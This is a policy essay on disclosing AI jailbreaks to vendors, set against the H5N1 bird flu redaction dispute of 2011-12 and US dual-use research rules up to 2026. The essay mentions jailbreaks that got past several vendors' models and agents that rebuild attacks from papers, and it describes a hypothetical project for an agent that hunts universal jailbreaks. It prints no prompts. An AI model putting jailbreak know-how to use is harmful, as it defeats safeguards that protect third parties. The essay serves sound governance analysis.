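A jailbreak often works on models from several companies, whereas a software flaw usually belongs to one product, whose maker can be expected to fix it. In *ADVERSA*, the same general approach got past both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the first attempt. A researcher who finds such a jailbreak has to find a contact at each company and agree on a publication date with all of them. If one company is slow, the others' users may have to wait for information they could already use.

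Coordinated disclosure takes more work with every model tested. Lent and colleagues note that it depends on people writing to each other, while language researchers are under pressure to run their experiments on more and more models. Many products also run on a model supplied by another company, so a product's maker may receive a report about a weakness it can't fix, and the researcher may not know whose model it is.

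Some companies doubt that a complete fix is possible. Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and cite OpenAI's view that problems with model behaviour are not separate flaws it can fix directly. A company can train a model to refuse the reported prompt or add a filter that catches it, but a reworded version may still work. An embargo therefore protects people less if it ends with a partial fix like these instead of a patch.

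Advance notice of jailbreaks is useful because companies can strengthen their safeguards, even if they can't perfect them. If companies could do nothing about jailbreaks, they would have no reason to pay $50,000 for one. The tests by Fang and colleagues and by FAR.AI also show that models differ widely in how well they resist known attacks.

People also disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Among the vendors that excluded some kind of AI flaw, eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact and seven considered the behaviour normal for the model. Five objected that such flaws were hard to reproduce, which is a real difficulty with systems that may answer the same question differently each time. Google rejected jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session.

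Google's reason makes sense if security means protecting users from attackers, for example by fixing a flaw that leaks customer data. But in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and any harm falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a fraud. The victim may have no relationship with the company and no way to know that its model was involved.

Piao and colleagues compare this with spell-checkers, since nobody expects a spell-checker's makers to stop it from improving the grammar of an abusive letter. The comparison works for the rude language that OpenAI excludes, but less well when a model gives someone dangerous help they couldn't easily have found elsewhere. The companies seem to accept this, since their largest rewards concern biological and chemical weapons.

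Agents make the difference between these two approaches matter more. If an agent can build a text jailbreak from a paper in half an hour, a company that first learns of the attack from the paper has almost no time to respond. Notice before publication would give it weeks. But because most policies exclude jailbreaks, authors can easily conclude that they needn't give notice.

### Proposals for reporting flaws and protecting researchers

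In 2024, Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure" for AI, which would widen the range of problems that can be reported. Developers would document what a model is for and how it should behave, and outsiders could report any departure from that, including biased results as well as security holes. An independent panel would settle disputes. A researcher reporting a jailbreak would have to show only that the model had done something its developer said it shouldn't, not that the jailbreak was a vulnerability in the traditional sense.

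Piao and colleagues also cite calls for standard reports and for relays that pass each report along the supply chain. A relay would help with jailbreaks that affect several companies, because the researcher would write one report and someone else would find the right recipients. Piao and colleagues themselves recommend, more modestly, that a company that builds on another's model either forward relevant reports or tell researchers whose model it uses.

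Some people think AI doesn't need a separate disclosure system. They argue that a company should fix a flaw that leaks private data whether the cause is a database error or a prompt injection, and that ordinary disclosure policies already cover this. The argument is good for data leaks but doesn't help with jailbreaks, which leak no one's data and which those policies tend to exclude.

A relay would also create a risk, because it would hold working attacks that no company had yet dealt with, and every extra recipient could leak them. Limiting each report to the affected companies would reduce that risk, though identifying them would take time and testing.

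Companies must also decide what to do with reports of problems they can't fully fix. Piao and colleagues recommend separate channels for safety reports, better monitoring of trends, and enough data sharing for outsiders to study the harm, but they don't go as far as asking vendors to treat harmful output as a vulnerability. Under their approach, the public would learn more about how often safeguards fail, but a company would be under less pressure to improve them than if it faced a reported flaw with a publication date.

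Researchers also want a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but only 18% of the others. Lent and colleagues explain that the US Department of Justice advises prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this is only a guideline, which the department could change.

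A promise not to sue may not be enough for researchers who study jailbreaks. Testing a jailbreak means repeatedly asking a model for things its maker forbids. The company's monitoring is meant to catch such requests, so researchers may lose access to the model halfway through a study. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore asked AI companies to protect good-faith researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Anthropic's safe harbour covers legal action but doesn't mention suspensions, and Anthropic decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

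Companies are understandably wary of going further, because someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be doing research. One answer is to identify researchers in advance. Anthropic already requires participants in its bug bounty to register with a special email address and label their traffic, which helps it investigate and confirm their reports. A similar scheme for jailbreaks could also help companies recognise known researchers' accounts and avoid suspending them, but it would favour people with a recognised employer or a record of earlier reports. It might shut out people who work without an institution, such as the researcher who wrote *ADVERSA*.

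Broader reporting schemes would also bring in more reports, and agents can write them quickly. Anthropic's policy allows the company to close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical, and it requires a working demonstration with each submission. Standard forms would make reports easier to sort but no more likely to be true. Companies could use agents to check the reports, since an agent that can rebuild a jailbreak from a paper should also be able to test one from a well-written report.

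## The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two teams of virologists to remove key details from finished papers on H5N1 bird flu, a request that its members called unprecedented in the life sciences. By the end of March 2012 the board had changed its mind, and both papers later appeared in full. The redaction plan failed partly because the research came to seem less dangerous than the board had feared, and partly because nobody had a lawful and practical way to get the missing details to the people who needed them.

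### From the announcement to publication

H5N1 mainly infects birds. People rarely catch it, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by early 2012 had died. The true death rate is probably lower, since that figure covers only confirmed cases. Virologists did not know whether the virus could ever spread through the air between mammals. Two groups funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, set out to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each group produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people.

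Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Tiki-Toki's online timeline *H5N1* lists articles about it in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* later that month, before the NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for a security review. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority over what the journals printed.

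The board's advice became public on 20 December. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out "methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who meant harm. It also wanted the authors to say more about the benefits of the work and the safety measures they had taken. The government said it was working on a secure way to share the full details with people who had a legitimate need. The board's members said they were unanimous in a January article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

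On 20 January 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on the transmissible viruses. The journals held the papers back as well.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of the two papers. They agreed that redaction would not work for these papers and that the research pause should continue until the authorities had settled the safety conditions. Most also preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) names two people who did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the studies.

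Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the group's make-up favoured openness, because it included so many scientists and because the WHO wanted to protect an agreement on sharing virus samples. That is a fair reason to give less weight to the group's preference for full publication. It matters less for the finding about redaction, because the whole group agreed that nobody could set up a restricted-access system quickly.

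The NSABB met again in private on 29 and 30 March. Fouchier and Kawaoka had both revised their papers, and the members saw unpublished data on the spread of the virus and received a classified security briefing. The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

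The majority believed that the paper from Fouchier's team did not describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that it did, and that the paper would help someone misuse the work in the near term. Fouchier had said in February that his virus was less contagious and less harmful than early press reports had suggested, according to the medical news site MDedge. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, though virologists disagreed about how it would behave in people.

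Some people objected to how the board reached its new position. CIDRAP News' *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate* cites an earlier story in which a board member accused officials of stacking the deck, and mentions a congressman's questions about the process. The complaint is hard to assess because outsiders could not see the new data or hear the briefing that preceded the vote.

Francis Collins, the NIH director, announced on 20 April that he and the US health secretary accepted the advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier obtained an export licence from the Dutch government. His paper then appeared in *Science* on 22 June, according to the timeline kept by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council. The research pause, planned for 60 days, was still in force that month.

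### The arguments for and against full publication

The main argument for publishing the details was that health officials who knew which genetic changes to look for could check samples from birds and people and respond before a dangerous strain spread. Fouchier argued that countries should stamp out any outbreak where such changes appeared. If that failed, researchers would at least have had time to test vaccines and drugs, which he thought could save months in a pandemic.

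The six dissenters on the board doubted that publishing the changes would soon improve surveillance. They wrote that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in real time, and that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory. Looking too hard for the published changes could distract officials from more important ones. These are good reasons to expect little benefit in the first few years, but weaker reasons for permanent secrecy, because surveillance can improve, though the skills needed to misuse the papers can also spread.

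Readers of the redacted versions would still have learned that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and governments could have acted on that warning, for example by stockpiling vaccines. The argument was therefore about how much value the redacted details added, which depended heavily on whether particular laboratories would use them.

Board members worried most about deliberate misuse. David Franz did not want to give useful information to amateurs or terrorists, and Michael Osterholm spoke of a "road map" for bad actors. Fouchier and two colleagues replied that methods for making similar viruses were already widely available in print, so nobody with bad intentions needed their paper. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, answers that a paper also collects scattered information and explains it clearly, which would otherwise take a reader time and skill. His answer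 seems right, and it applies equally to the common defence of jailbreak papers that their ingredients are already public.

Other laboratories might repeat the experiment less carefully than the team in Rotterdam and accidentally infect one of their own staff. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of an accidental infection somewhere approached 20% over ten years. Fouchier replied that research had never started a pandemic. That is some comfort, but laboratory infections have gone unnoticed before, including with the SARS virus.

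Another complaint was that the review came too late. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner asked the White House in March 2012 why officials had not recognised the problem earlier. John Holdren, the director of its science policy office, replied that the NIH had reviewed the proposals several times but had no step aimed at dual-use risks. By the time the board gave its advice, the main result had been public for three months, and editors and peer reviewers had read the papers in full.

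Asking late damaged the board's authority more than it weakened the case for its request, because the board wanted to withhold the details and the press had mostly reported the result. It isn't clear how much detail had already got out. In an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that Fouchier later stopped discussing the disputed details in public, but had already presented his first results in Malta. The board concluded in March that scientists and funders should deal with such questions early in a project.

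### Why partial publication failed

The plan needed a system for giving the withheld details to the right people, and none existed. Holdren said the government had never needed one, because the board had never before recommended holding back part of a paper. The WHO group asked who would decide which laboratories qualified, who would run the system, how it would send the information securely, and whether the recipients could keep it confidential. Surveillance laboratories are in many countries, including poor ones where H5N1 circulates. The group concluded that nobody could answer these questions in time to be useful.

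Without a system for sharing the details, the journals had little reason to cooperate. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that many flu researchers needed the details, and that his journal would publish in full by default as long as there was no other way to reach them. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, also insisted that researchers must have access. Enemark describes a survey of 127 journal editors in 27 countries. Based on the survey, Daniel Patrone and colleagues predicted that editors would be reluctant to withhold dual-use research unless someone could identify legitimate readers and get the research to them.

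Export-control laws, which restrict sending goods and some technical information abroad, made selective sharing harder still. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported that, according to Holdren, officials had found serious legal and procedural obstacles to giving the full papers only to selected scientists. The European rules show part of the difficulty. They exempt information in the public domain, which can make it easier to publish a paper than to share it with a few people. A researcher may need a licence to email unpublished details to a flu laboratory in Indonesia, but anyone may send them anywhere once the paper is published.

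The US Freedom of Information Act was another potential obstacle because it lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds. An agency that kept the full papers to distribute them would have needed a legal ground for refusing everyone else who asked.

Redaction also seemed unlikely to keep the details secret. The WHO group noted that both teams had used familiar techniques, and some participants thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts without much difficulty. Nobody tested this expert opinion, but if it was correct, redaction would have slowed the less expert surveillance laboratories while doing little to stop a skilled virologist.

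Withholding the methods could also harm diplomatic relations. Countries where H5N1 circulates supply the virus samples that researchers elsewhere study, and under a WHO agreement adopted in 2011, those countries were supposed to share in the benefits. The NSABB's majority feared that these countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and become less willing to cooperate. Enemark adds that a government that conceals methods it considers relevant to weapons might be suspected of developing such weapons itself.

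The board reversed its position on the two revised papers, but it still favoured withholding some details. The majority said that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus both highly dangerous and transmissible through the air. It also expected other findings to emerge "in the very near future" that would be too dangerous to publish openly, and it urged the government to quickly create a system of controlled access.

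Enemark proposes one such system for the European Union, a permit that would let a researcher send the complete findings to a list of named people. This would give governments a middle option between censorship and full publication. To avoid suspicion abroad, the government would also pass the findings to diplomats from every country that has signed the Biological Weapons Convention. This is a serious weakness, because so many people would have the findings that the details might not stay secret for long.

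### The Dutch export licence

Unlike the NSABB, the Dutch government had the legal power to control the export of some research. A 2009 European regulation requires a licence to send certain dual-use goods and information out of the European Union, and its list includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses. In April 2012 the government decided that Fouchier needed a licence to submit his manuscript to *Science*, which is based in the United States. No European country had previously required such a licence for a journal submission.

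Fouchier at first refused to apply, saying he didn't want to set a precedent. He told *Nature*'s news service that once *Science* had the paper, the First Amendment would protect its right to publish. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

The government invited experts to a meeting in The Hague on 23 April. Fouchier applied for a licence after the meeting, under protest, and received it on 27 April, so the formal decision took at most four days. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie*, Henk Bleker (2012), the state secretary responsible for the decision, told parliament that he had taken into account the NSABB's positive advice and the US government's acceptance of it. In a second letter with the same title, published a month later by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2012), he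 added that thirty experts had attended. He had asked them for their views on risks and benefits but not for a recommendation.

The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court, citing the regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the judges saw making H5N1 airborne as a practical goal and ruled that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. They also found that the study went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s interest in it as a sign that it was new.

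Authors have to show that their work is new to get into a leading journal, but they may have to argue that it isn't new to avoid export control. Jailbreak researchers face a milder version of this conflict when they present an attack as original in the body of a paper and as adding little risk in the ethics statement.

An appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in 2015. Enemark dates the decision to 18 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July, but they agree on the reasoning. The court held that Fouchier had already received his licence, so there was nothing left to decide, and that the lower court should never have heard the case. It did not rule on whether his work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

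The government did not change its policy. The health minister told a member of parliament in writing that the ruling left the export-control system intact and that researchers must check before publication whether they need a licence (Ziengs and Schippers, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2015). Van der Bruggen thought most people involved shared that view. Anyone who wanted to contest the requirement would have to go to court before applying, which could delay a paper for years.

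The licence led to no redactions, and the rule fits the risk badly because it covers only listed pathogens and only papers sent across a border. Fouchier pointed out that the list did not include H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had killed 43 people in 2013. According to van der Bruggen, a paper in a Dutch journal would not formally need a licence, even though readers abroad could see it within minutes.

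Dutch scientists also had a code of conduct on biosecurity, adopted in 2007, and Fouchier had sat on its advisory board. Van der Bruggen saw no contradiction, because the code was meant to make researchers think about misuse and contained no rules on which experiments or papers were acceptable. He and others recommended a permanent commission that scientists could consult during a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that two of its own offices had enough expertise.

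### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can't get from written instructions alone. A recipe can tell a cook to knead dough until it is elastic, but a beginner has to handle a lot of dough to learn how that feels. Laboratory work involves many such judgements, and someone with the full text of a paper can still fail to reproduce a result that depends on them.

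Enemark raises this as a reason to give less weight to the risk of misuse. He cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on the spread of biological weapons, which found that an organisation's structure and management strongly affect whether it can use knowledge it has acquired. Both are hard to transfer. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier as saying that terrorists had much easier options than modifying H5N1. The Dutch health minister also considered a biological attack unlikely, partly because making an effective weapon is technically very complex.

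How much protection redaction gives depends on the reader. An experienced virologist with a good laboratory has most of the necessary skill and, if the WHO group was right, could fill in what a redacted paper left out. Redaction makes the most difference for people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which here means those who can do the laboratory work but would not have designed the experiment. Nobody knows how many such people exist or whether any would want to cause a pandemic.

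No one measured how much skill people would need to reproduce the work in the two papers. Nobody could responsibly give the H5N1 papers to novices to see how far they got, whereas Fang and colleagues could give jailbreak papers to agents and time the results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence concerns weapons proliferation, and Enemark says only that it may hold for pathogen research more generally. The need for tacit knowledge was a plausible reason for calm in 2012, but people who relied on it were making an educated guess.

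The skill needed to repeat a published experiment does not protect against accidents, and may even give false reassurance, because the laboratories most likely to repeat the experiment are those that have that skill. They can learn from a paper how to make the virus without learning the habits that kept the original team safe.

The lesson that a community can publish a dangerous method in full with little harm is the one that depends most on tacit knowledge. For a text jailbreak, an agent can supply the skill, and the only equipment needed is access to a model. Anyone who cites the H5N1 papers as a precedent for publishing AI attacks in full is therefore relying on a barrier that most of those attacks lack. The precedent applies better to attacks that still require scarce hardware or long experiments.

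Redaction failed mostly for reasons that had nothing to do with laboratory skill. Editors, officials and scientists had no agreed list of legitimate readers and no secure way to reach them, and they could not create either in the few months before publication. An AI researcher who offers attack materials to vetted colleagues has the same problem on a smaller scale. The law may also treat private sharing more strictly than open publication, whatever the subject. And if human experts could fill the gaps in a redacted flu paper, agents may be able to do the same for an attack paper, especially when they can test many guesses with little effort.

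The lesson about timing also holds regardless of tacit knowledge. Once Fouchier had spoken in Malta and both papers were with the journals, only poor options remained. On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, the US government therefore issued an oversight policy that called for regular review of federally funded projects while the research was under way.

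## US rules for dual-use research of concern, 2012 to 2026

In March 2012, the US government responded to the H5N1 papers by issuing a policy on dual-use research of concern. It was the first of several policies that moved control from the finished paper to the decision to fund the work. The policies are conditions of federal funding, and a laboratory that breaks them can lose that funding.

Most of the argument has been about gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments.

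| Rule | What triggers review | Who decides | When | What happens to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 report (advice only) | Seven kinds of experiment | University biosafety committee, then a national one | Before the experiment | Left to scientists and journals |
| 2012 policy | 15 listed agents and seven effects | Funding agency | At the proposal and during the work | Agency may ask for redaction or classify the work |
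| 2014 policy | The same | University panel, then funding agency | Before and during the work | Plan for communicating results |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced pandemic pathogens | Funding agency, advised by a health department panel | Before funding | Funder must expect responsible communication |
| 2024 policy | Longer list and nine effects, or enhanced pandemic pathogens | University panel and agency, plus a department panel for the riskiest work | Before funding and during the work | Plan for communicating results |
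| 2025 order | Seven effects, any agent | Funding agencies, guided by the White House | At once, including work under way | No procedure |
| 2026 policy | Seven effects, any agent | Funding agency, advised by one federal body | Before funding and during the work | Plan may require telling the journal in advance |

### From a list of experiments to a funding ban

In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began: those that would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, help it escape detection or make it easier to use as a weapon. The committee wanted universities' biosafety committees to do the first review because they already reviewed genetic engineering. The government set up the advisory board that the report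 recommended, the NSABB, but did not make the reviews compulsory, and in 2011 the board was reviewing H5N1 research that had already been written up as manuscripts.

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review research, but only on 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. A project on one of these needed further review if it might have any of seven effects, most of them similar to those in the 2004 report. The agency could then ask for a safer design or agree with the researchers on how and when to communicate the results. If that wasn't enough, it could classify the research, stop funding it or ask the researchers to redact their paper. Redaction was still voluntary, as it had been for the H5N1 teams, but the agency now had a reason to raise it before a journal was involved.

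A researcher could check the list of agents in a minute, but a list can omit a dangerous pathogen, and this one omitted the coronavirus that causes SARS.

In 2014 the government made universities responsible for the first stage of review. Researchers had to identify relevant projects themselves, and a panel of at least five people at their institution assessed the risk and drafted a plan to reduce it. The rules also covered privately funded work on the listed agents if the institution received federal money for life-science research. Panel members know the laboratory well, but they usually work for the institution that would lose the grant.

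Accidents at government laboratories led to a pause in October 2014 on funding for some work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It led to guidance in January 2017 and a health department framework that December. The framework required a panel from across the department to review a proposal before the department released any money if the experiment might produce a pathogen that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt.

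Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that the US system was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. Each policy had taken years to develop, usually in response to the most obvious threat at the time. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had just merged several overlapping policies into one. The merged policy put research on listed biological agents in one category and research on enhanced pandemic pathogens in another, with an extra review for the second.

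The merged policy barely took effect. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave institutions until 6 May 2025 to prepare. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* said that the order superseded the agency's use of the 2024 policy, and that NIH would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

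The order defined this as work on a disease-causing agent or toxin that makes it more harmful or more transmissible, according to the text quoted by the University of Maine. In June 2025 NIH began terminating such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspending the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to the NIH director on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that the suspensions included research essential to public health.

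People who wanted tighter control were also unhappy. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines for the new rules had passed with nothing published. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, called this "very disappointing". Without the new rules, the suspended projects had no review to pass and no restart date.

### The policy of July 2026

The government dated the replacement 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

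- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
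- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These are nearly the same seven effects that triggered extra review in 2012. The new policy drops the list of agents and makes the effects grounds for refusing funding. It also drops a 2012 exception for work on immunity that had a clinical or agricultural justification, though a footnote says the value of medical countermeasures should be taken into account.

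A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes. An agency may fund it after an outside review establishes that it isn't in the banned category.

The lead researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and the university's panel write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying. If the agency is interested, the researcher and panel write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, including any changes needed to keep the experiment out of the banned category. The plan goes to a single national review body, which makes a recommendation before the agency decides. The review body should answer within 90 days, or 30 days for emergencies and national security.

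The policy calls this an "independent third-party review body". It is independent of the applicants, and perhaps of the officials who manage their grants, but not of the government, because funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

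After the grant is awarded, the university's panel checks the plan at least once a year. A researcher whose work may have crossed into the banned category must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raised no concern.

Penalties include immediate loss of current funding and up to five years without federal money for life-science research. They can apply even when a researcher fails to recognise an unexpected dangerous result. The U.S. Government also wants every award to make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, the law it uses to recover money obtained by false statements. A carelessly completed form could then lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant, and a university may be held responsible for its employee's violation.

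The policy's rules on publication are comparatively mild. If a journal asks authors to identify sensitive research, the authors must describe the precautions they took, any limits on information that came with their funding, and the status of the university's review. Journals "should consider" special procedures, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. A risk plan can require researchers to tell a journal about the work before submitting it, and universities must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The policy contains no procedure for redacting a paper. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says the government doesn't mean to impede researchers' ability to publish.

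This is a reasonable lesson to take from 2012, when nobody could make partial publication work. But it depends almost entirely on predicting results. If a harmless-looking project produces a dangerous result, the researcher has to stop and report it, and the government still has no system for sharing the details with those who need them, though the NSABB asked for one in March 2012.

### The missed deadline

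Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to tell institutions how to apply the policy. NIH seems to have missed the deadline. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, had entries up to 16 November but still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. It isn't clear whether any other agency met the deadline, or whether the review body, due by 18 October, has been set up.

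The policy gives agencies some justification for waiting, because another passage allows them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance specific to their missions. Universities must have their panels and training in place by then too, so they may have very little time to act on the guidance.

The delay hurts people whose work is on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects stay paused until the agency has set its own requirements. Some have been waiting since mid-2025 for a review that could find they were never dangerous.

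### Is the wording too vague?

Even some supporters of tighter rules find the policy hard to interpret. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch as saying that its application could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch has long argued for stricter control. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he cautiously supported the 2025 order when other experts were already calling its wording vague and overly broad. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said she thought the new policy was meant to chill infectious disease research in general.

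ASM (2026) objects in particular to the unclear line between "dangerous" and "potential" dangerous research. The objection seems right, because one category covers work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and the other covers work that "could potentially" lead to it. The policy defines a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood, which rules out far-fetched scenarios. But it doesn't set the likelihood at which a risk becomes substantial, and that threshold determines whether a project is reviewed or refused.

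The policy leaves much to judgement, and two reviewers could both apply it as written yet disagree about research on tuberculosis. A laboratory studying how the disease becomes resistant to a drug may well produce resistant bacteria, which is an outcome the policy lists. Whether the government may fund the work then depends on whether it could have significant negative consequences for society. One reviewer might point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it, and another that resistant strains are already a serious problem in many countries.

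Supporters reply that the old system was worse. ASPR says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single, clear one. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced it as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In a local news report, MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, he says that most biomedical research greatly benefits society and that the policy gives the closest scrutiny to extraordinary risks.

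A single policy is an improvement on several, but it can still be unclear. Agencies' guidance and the review body's annual reports could settle the difficult cases over time, as court decisions do for a broadly worded law. Until that guidance appears, a cautious researcher has good reason to avoid any work that might fall under the policy, since someone who misjudges whether it applies can lose five years of funding. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM says he would prefer to invest in safer facilities and training.

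### What the rules don't reach

A company that pays for its own research and wants no federal money can ignore the ban. The policy states that stopping all such work would require a new law, and leaves a working group to consider the options. But a university with federal life-science funding must report each year any privately funded work in either category. A draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would go further by applying NIH's safety rules to all biomedical research with biohazards at any institution that takes NIH money. The comment period closed in October, and NIH has not yet decided.

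The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* would strengthen review by creating a separate federal agency whose board would examine proposed funding for life-science research, but it too covers only federal funding.

The ban covers foreign research only if American money pays for it. The government will not fund life-science research in countries of concern, and in other foreign countries it will fund potentially risky work only if it considers local oversight adequate. If this rule had existed before the H5N1 dispute, it could have stopped NIH from paying for Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam, but a Dutch or European funder could have paid instead. The policy merely encourages other governments to stop such work, though this may have some effect, since Wolinetz told the Senate that many governments take ideas from the American rules.

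A rule that works from a list can miss new risks. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on possible consequences. This approach would cover a newly discovered virus immediately, but critics complain that it is vague. A bill published by a member of the U.S. House of Representatives offers a compromise in which a board could add to a written list of research categories by majority vote. Researchers would know what the rules covered, and the board could fill a gap without waiting for Congress.

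The 2026 policy deliberately leaves the new risk from artificial intelligence alone. It doesn't ban purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person of concern. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Leaving design work largely unrestricted is easier to defend for biology than it would be for software, because a virus designed on a computer still has to be made in a laboratory.

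### An attack project on AI models, step by step

Suppose a university team applies for a federal grant to build an AI agent that searches for universal jailbreaks. The team wants to test commercial models, including on questions about biological weapons, and to publish the agent's code. The 2026 policy wouldn't apply, because the team works with software, not a biological agent. Would anything else provide similar oversight?

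A virologist has to declare a risky project before applying for federal funding. A team building an agent for attack research on AI has nothing to declare, because no federal policy defines which research of that kind is dangerous. The team may not have to address misuse until it fills out a conference checklist, after the agent is finished.

At the university, a panel with the relevant expertise reviews the virologist's experiment. Most universities have an ethics board for research on people, but it usually doesn't cover a project that only sends prompts to a model. There are exceptions, such as a programme Stanford has run in which a panel reviews the social risks of some AI proposals before the university releases the money. Panels like this could ask the team, while it can still redesign the project, whether it needs to publish the search program.

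No national body would review the proposal either. The funding agency would ask whether the science was good. Its reviewers might raise the risk of misuse, but they have no duty to do so and no agreed standard for what to refuse.

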